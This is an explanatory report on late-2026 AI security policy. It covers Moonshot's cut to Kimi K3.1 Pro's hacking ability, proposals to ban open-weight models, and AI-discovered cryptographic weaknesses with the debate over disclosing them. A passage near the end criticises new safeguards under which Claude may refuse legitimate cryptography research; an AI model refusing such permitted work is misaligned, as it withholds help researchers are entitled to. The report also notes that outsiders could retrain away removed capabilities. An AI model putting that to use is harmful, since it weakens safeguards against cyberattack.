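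In October Moonshot tried a compromise between full release and no release by removing cyberattack material from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. K3 had scored 33 per cent. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that autonomous AI will make hacking much worse.

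| | Score on the hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro before the cut | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

Without Moonshot's cut, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.5 points over K3. The cut removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, and doubled the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5 to 19 per cent. That could matter in an attack with many steps, where one failure may end the attempt. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 81 per cent chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed about 96 per cent of the time. Retrying would help less if the model always failed at the same tasks.

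According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), K3.1 Pro is mostly the same model as K3 with better later training. Much of the improvement in hacking survived the data removal, which suggests that it came from general progress in programming. This makes data removal less promising for software than for biology. A model trained without data on certain viruses may know little about them, as the makers of Evo 2 hoped, but a model that writes and repairs complicated programs has already learned much of what an attacker needs. Removing that knowledge would make the model worse at the programming people want it for.

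The cut does not seem to have hurt Moonshot's market position. The weights became public on 4 November, and Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by early December K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Maier also found it unusual that Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, frankly explained how the company had measured and reduced its model's ability to write attacks. Other developers could copy the method. With the weights, outsiders can check whether the cut worked, or try to undo it by training the model on the missing material.

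Moonshot's decision was better than publishing the stronger version, and legitimate users lost relatively little by it. But anyone who thought K3 was too dangerous to release in July should be more worried by K3.1 Pro, since even the reduced model scored about two and a half times as high. The result of a mandatory test of the kind Amodei proposed would presumably depend on the final score, regardless of how much Moonshot had lowered it.

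### What a ban would look like

In November the legal magazine *Lawfare* published *Where the Weight Lies*, an analysis by Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026). It examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on. The answers depend on whether the ban applies to publishers, hosts or users.

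The US government could forbid American companies to publish weights, but not Moonshot. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but would not stop it from posting weights or stop Americans from downloading them. A ban that bound only American publishers would leave Chinese companies as the main source of the best open models, which is the opposite of what the ban's supporters want.

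Companies that host the models are easier to regulate. Tech Policy Press argues that people usually need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and that all these companies are subject to American law. It compares a ban on models that fail safety tests to gun control, which it says makes people safer even though some criminals evade it.

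The comparison fits running a model better than copying it. At half a byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. People could pass copies around long after Hugging Face deleted the original. But a criminal with the file would still need dozens of expensive chips to run it, and a cloud company renting them out might notice how they were being used. So a ban enforced at cloud companies could deter opportunists for a while. It would hardly hinder a foreign intelligence service with its own computers, and it would become less effective as smaller models gained the same capabilities.

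A ban on users would be the hardest to enforce fairly. An American company might run K3 on its own servers, where no inspector would see it, or use a European service without knowing which model was behind it. It might also use a version retrained by another American company, and officials would have to decide how much retraining turns a Chinese model into an American one. Honest companies would mostly obey the ban, but Amodei was not worried about them.

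A ban would also face a challenge in court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The fact that Moonshot is foreign wouldn't help the government much. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request delivery of communist propaganda mailed from abroad, because it burdened the recipients' rights. If weights are speech, Americans who want to download K3 could make a similar argument.

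The government has begun to review models without settling these questions. By October the Trump administration had a framework that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A secret standard is particularly hard on developers of open models, who cannot undo a release.

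Several less drastic measures are available. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, suggests prosecuting the theft of trade secrets, enforcing rules against fraudulent accounts, and limiting prohibited organisations' access to chips and large-scale computing. The government could also refuse to buy Chinese models but still let private companies run them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

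Other proposals make release depend on testing. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* would let any model, Chinese or not, into the American market if it passed tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would let a model become more open as its developer showed it was safe. Both proposals are close to Amodei's position. They would still need a way to enforce restrictions on a foreign publisher whose model failed, which again means acting through the hosts.

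Sovereignty gives other countries a reason to resist an American ban. Lutnick's order in June showed that the US government could cut off foreign users of a hosted American model in an afternoon. Nobody can do that to a government that has downloaded K3. But open weights may create a different dependence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's approach to that of the telecoms company Huawei: give the model away, sell products and services around it, and profit when customers find it hard to leave.

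China's government may have more influence than America's over how long Chinese companies keep publishing open-weight models, because it can stop Moonshot from publishing its next model and Washington cannot. Uren reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including new open-weight models. He doubts that Beijing will be comfortable for long with companies publishing powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

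## The undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Officials who wanted to restrict Kimi K3 could look for the file and the companies hosting it. A mathematical discovery is harder to restrict, because anyone who understands it can write it down again. In 2026 AI models began finding weaknesses in cryptography, and the companies that owned them had to decide how much to tell the public. Anthropic published attacks in July and November. In December Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged more serious discoveries but kept the details secret.

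### Findings that were safe to publish

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, a post dated 28 July 2026, describes two attacks that the model Claude Mythos Preview found. One is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that lets a computer check that a message or website comes from its supposed source. The other is on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher that uses a shared secret key.

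HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if anyone built a large enough one. It was a candidate in a competition held by NIST, the US standards institute, and had survived two years of expert review. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In about 60 hours the model found a symmetry in this lattice that makes the secret key easier to recover. For a small version of HAWK, the expected number of steps fell from 2^64 to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the security, but HAWK would then lose many of its advantages over other schemes.

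The model attacked a version of AES that normally scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works only if three of those rounds are left out. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its kind, but the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. At a trillion messages a second, that would take more than a trillion years.

Anthropic could publish both attacks safely because nobody had deployed HAWK and nobody protects data with seven-round AES. A long delay would therefore have protected no one. Publication also helped NIST, which learned of HAWK's weakness before deciding whether to adopt it. As a precaution, Anthropic still told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of the results to the US government and other companies.

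Each attack cost only about $100,000 to find, and the researcher who supervised the work on HAWK was not an expert in lattice cryptography. The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers a key.

At the end of the post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model broke a system that people were using. It thought universities, governments and companies should all help answer that question.

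On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography. These worried people more, because lattices are a leading foundation for the encryption meant to replace today's. The new attack needs a quantum computer, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that threatening any deployed system would take computing resources "of astronomical proportions". The papers did not improve the known attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes. Anthropic could publish an attack on important systems because nobody has a machine that could carry it out.

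### The warning of 2 December

Two days later the NSA told the operators of US national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The operators already faced a 1 January deadline under the agency's existing rules, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The announcement, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), gave a new reason to hurry, which was that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use".

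The NSA and two other agencies also said, in a statement for the general public, that AI had solved open mathematical problems with implications for cryptography, but that this was not "an immediate and widespread threat" (The Intellectualist, 2026, *NSA and Tech Giants Urge Rapid Encryption Upgrades After Undisclosed AI Discoveries*). Eight companies, including Apple, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible.

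Nobody said publicly which systems were weak, but experts soon made a good guess. The NSA had told organisations to look for certain older cryptographic methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Filippo Valsorda (2026) noticed that the NSA's examples covered all elliptic curves except the larger ones, and left out RSA. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a mathematical curve to agree on secret keys and sign messages. Web browsers and messaging apps rely on it, typically with 256-bit curves. Valsorda concluded on the day of the warning that these curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA could hardly have prevented such guesses, because useful advice about what to replace also reveals what is unsafe.

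The missing details led to conflicting advice. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had attended a briefing but could not say what he had learned, and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needed replacing. Valsorda thought RSA might be adequate for a while. An organisation that could not immediately adopt the new methods needed to know who was right, because RSA was one of its few alternatives.

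Some people also connected the warning with Anthropic's lattice papers, and that connection would have made the recommended replacements look unsafe too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre corrected this on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms, "currently in use", and was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness and said people should not worry about their bank accounts.

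Investors worried anyway. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that Bitcoin, which uses elliptic-curve signatures to control who can spend coins, reached a two-year low. Prices move for many reasons, but people may imagine the details when a warning omits them.

### The reported request and the joint statement

Also on 3 December, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). These sources said the agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted only a small team, working closely with the NSA, to do any further research.

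The two companies issued a joint statement on 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. Their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

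They did not disclose their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries, or which algorithms were affected. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The statement did not mention a request to pause.

The companies also sped up their own move to post-quantum cryptography. They had expected it to take several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. This is some of the best public evidence that the danger is real, because a hurried migration is expensive and a company would be unlikely to undertake one for publicity. It does not show how practical the attack is, since the companies would have had to migrate eventually.

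*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December, uses unnamed sources to describe private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked for a pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

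VandeHei also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release. According to him, the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approved of the government's handling of encryption. If he is right, officials have gone well beyond the voluntary testing in President Trump's June executive order.

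The next day the *New York Times* reported that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography, as Valsorda had inferred. Its sources said that Anthropic had known since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated the result in November, according to Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

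| Question | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| What is weak? | Some cryptography in current use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | Elliptic-curve cryptography |
| Who found it, and when? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, in recent months | Anthropic by October, OpenAI in November |
| How serious is it? | No immediate threat to the public | The companies could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power |
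| Did the NSA ask for a pause? | The NSA disputes this; the joint statement does not mention it | Yes |
| Did the companies pause? | They have announced no pause | Unclear |

The reports and the denial may conflict less than they appear to, because the NSA could ask two companies to stop work on one subject without slowing AI in general. But if it made no such request, two news organisations were wrong about the central fact. No public document shows whether the NSA made the request.

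### Caution about disclosure and limits on discovery

In an essay on 4 December, Goldwasser argued that governments and companies should distinguish careful disclosure of discoveries from slowing discovery itself. She considers responsible disclosure essential when a finding threatens systems that people use, because others may need time to assess and repair the problem. She also welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers.

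She opposes slowing legitimate research. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause in the United States might only ensure that someone else finds the next weakness first.

Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data, and the essay discloses this. Her company benefits if customers stay confident in cryptography, particularly in lattices, on which most such products depend, and that is a reason to look for other support for her reassurances about lattices. Readers can judge her argument about research without relying on her authority.

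Anthropic and OpenAI cited the essay in their joint statement and defended their tests as a way to find weaknesses early. But they also announced stronger safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Claude may therefore refuse to help a professor test a common cipher, even though the professor's purpose is the same as Anthropic's. By Goldwasser's reasoning, this limits discovery by the independent researchers whose scrutiny she values. The companies could reduce the harm by giving vetted cryptographers fuller access, as Anthropic already plans to do for biologists.

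The reported request for a pause would also have stopped researchers from investigating, whereas in the disputes of the 1970s the NSA mainly tried to control what cryptographers published. The best justification for a pause is the risk of theft, since nobody can steal an attack that has not been developed. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that both companies remain vulnerable to state hackers. A brief pause while a company improves its security could therefore make sense, but a long one would leave the Americans knowing less about the weakness than a rival who kept working.

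### How much time secrecy can buy

Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, which is the most important fact for Goldwasser's argument. If two could do it within a few months, others probably can too. The July attacks were cheap, and companies outside the United States are not far behind.

The strength of this evidence depends on what "separately" means. If OpenAI already knew that Anthropic had found a weakness in elliptic curves, it had a valuable clue, because researchers work differently on a problem once they know it has a solution. Neither company has explained the word, and both are withholding dates that would help outsiders judge. Everyone now has the same clue. In Nick Bostrom's terms, the idea hazard is public and only the data hazard remains secret. On 5 December, Cook (2026) observed in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that rumours had become more precise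 over about two weeks.

Secrecy can still be useful if organisations replace the old methods before a rival finds the attack. To illustrate how quickly the protection might decline, suppose the first hostile rival finds the attack after an average of 12 months, an invented figure. Suppose also, as in Commey's model of delay, that the chance of a rival finding it in any given month stays constant until one does. The chance that no rival has found it after t months is then e^(−t/12).

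| Time the secret must last | Chance that it lasts |
|---|---|
| 7 months, until the companies plan to finish migrating | 56% |
| 49 months, until the end of 2030 | 2% |

Britain's timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Whitehouse did not change it, but he said the deadlines were not optional. In this example, the secret has a reasonable chance of lasting through the companies' schedule but almost no chance of lasting through Britain's. If the average wait were three months, it would have only about a 10 per cent chance of lasting through even the companies' shorter schedule.

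Nobody knows the real average. In July, open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at cyberattacks. Nobody has measured the gap for this kind of mathematics, but if it is the same, an open model could match Anthropic's October result between February and May 2027. Most countries would still be using much old encryption by then.

Withholding the method hinders defenders less here than it usually does in computer security. Engineers normally have to know what is wrong with a program to repair it, but they can replace an elliptic curve if they know only that it is unsafe and which standard to use instead. NIST has already published the replacements, and Whitehouse estimated that they protect about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. Reputable services and devices that update themselves will get the change automatically. Older equipment and the certificates that prove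 a website's identity will take longer. Valsorda warned that authentication is secure only when no vulnerable part remains.

A few defenders do need the details. Maintainers of the new standards would want to check that nobody can adapt the attack to them. Makers of devices that cannot be updated need to know how much an attack would cost, because a weakness that only a government can afford to exploit may be tolerable in a home appliance but not in a power station. Giving these people the method in confidence would protect users sooner than keeping it among two companies and a few agencies.

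### Checking a secret claim

Anyone could check Anthropic's July papers for mistakes, but the public has to accept the December claims largely on trust. The companies found the weaknesses, the NSA reported them, and Whitehouse said Britain had learned of them from its American partner through classified channels. His confirmation is valuable because British experts may have checked the result themselves, though he did not say they had.

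The NSA has the skill to assess the claim, but it also reads foreign communications, so an unrepaired weakness can be useful to it. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency had known of the weakness for more than a decade, because in 2015 it approved larger elliptic curves for top-secret information but not 256-bit ones. The suspicion is speculative, and a preference for a bigger safety margin would explain the choice equally well. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but his information came from the NSA, so outsiders cannot rule out either explanation.

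An independent cryptographer could test one part of the claim without learning the method. When Anthropic attacked a weakened version of another cipher in July, it could pick a random key and check whether the attack recovered it. The cryptographer could do the same for elliptic curves by creating a key in private and asking the company to find it. Success would prove that the attack works. If a full-sized key would take too much computing to break, the cryptographer could use a smaller one and compare the company's time with that of the best published method. This would reveal roughly how powerful the attack is, which the companies may not want, but defenders would also learn how urgent the problem is.

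The test would not show whether the new standards are safe from the same mathematics, or whether the companies were right to withhold the method. Someone has to examine the method to answer those questions. A small panel of cryptographers could review it in confidence and publish their conclusions. The panel would need members who work for neither the NSA nor the AI companies and who could disagree publicly.

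### When to publish

Responsible disclosure normally ends with publication after an agreed period for repairs. HAWK's designers had between one and two months. The joint statement gives no date for publishing the December methods.

An indefinite delay would give a few organisations lasting control over knowledge that everyone's security depends on. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The New Crypto Wars*, opposes such a monopoly and wants faster defence and accountable institutions instead. Vegter (2026), in *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is*, thinks the scare was overblown and worries more about the NSA's push to control cryptography research. Neither objection rules out a short delay. Anyone who thinks the attack is impractical has a particularly good reason to ask for an early publication date, because publishing an impractical attack does little harm.

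The usual wait before publishing a software flaw, often about 90 days, would be too short because no single company can repair elliptic curves for everyone. The end of June 2027 would be a reasonable date for a first review, because Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have moved their own systems by then. The independent panel could allow an extension if essential services were still exposed and had a credible plan to finish moving. Publication should come sooner if somebody else publishes the attack or starts using it, because secrecy would then mainly keep defenders ignorant.

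AI makes it harder to decide when the countdown to disclosure should start. Anthropic expects models to produce results faster than people can check them, so a company may have a possible attack for weeks before it knows whether it works. Announcing every candidate would cause repeated false alarms, but waiting for certainty could use up much of the time available for repairs. A company could tell a standards body in confidence as soon as it has a plausible attack on cryptography in use, and warn the public once someone confirms it.

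Messages already sent are the hardest problem. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later, and no migration can protect the copies they already have. Publishing the method in 2027 might expose medical records or the names of informants from 2020. Since some old messages will always be sensitive, this argument could justify keeping the method secret for decades, although it gets weaker as other people become able to find the method themselves. The panel should consider both how sensitive those messages are and how much secrecy still protects them.
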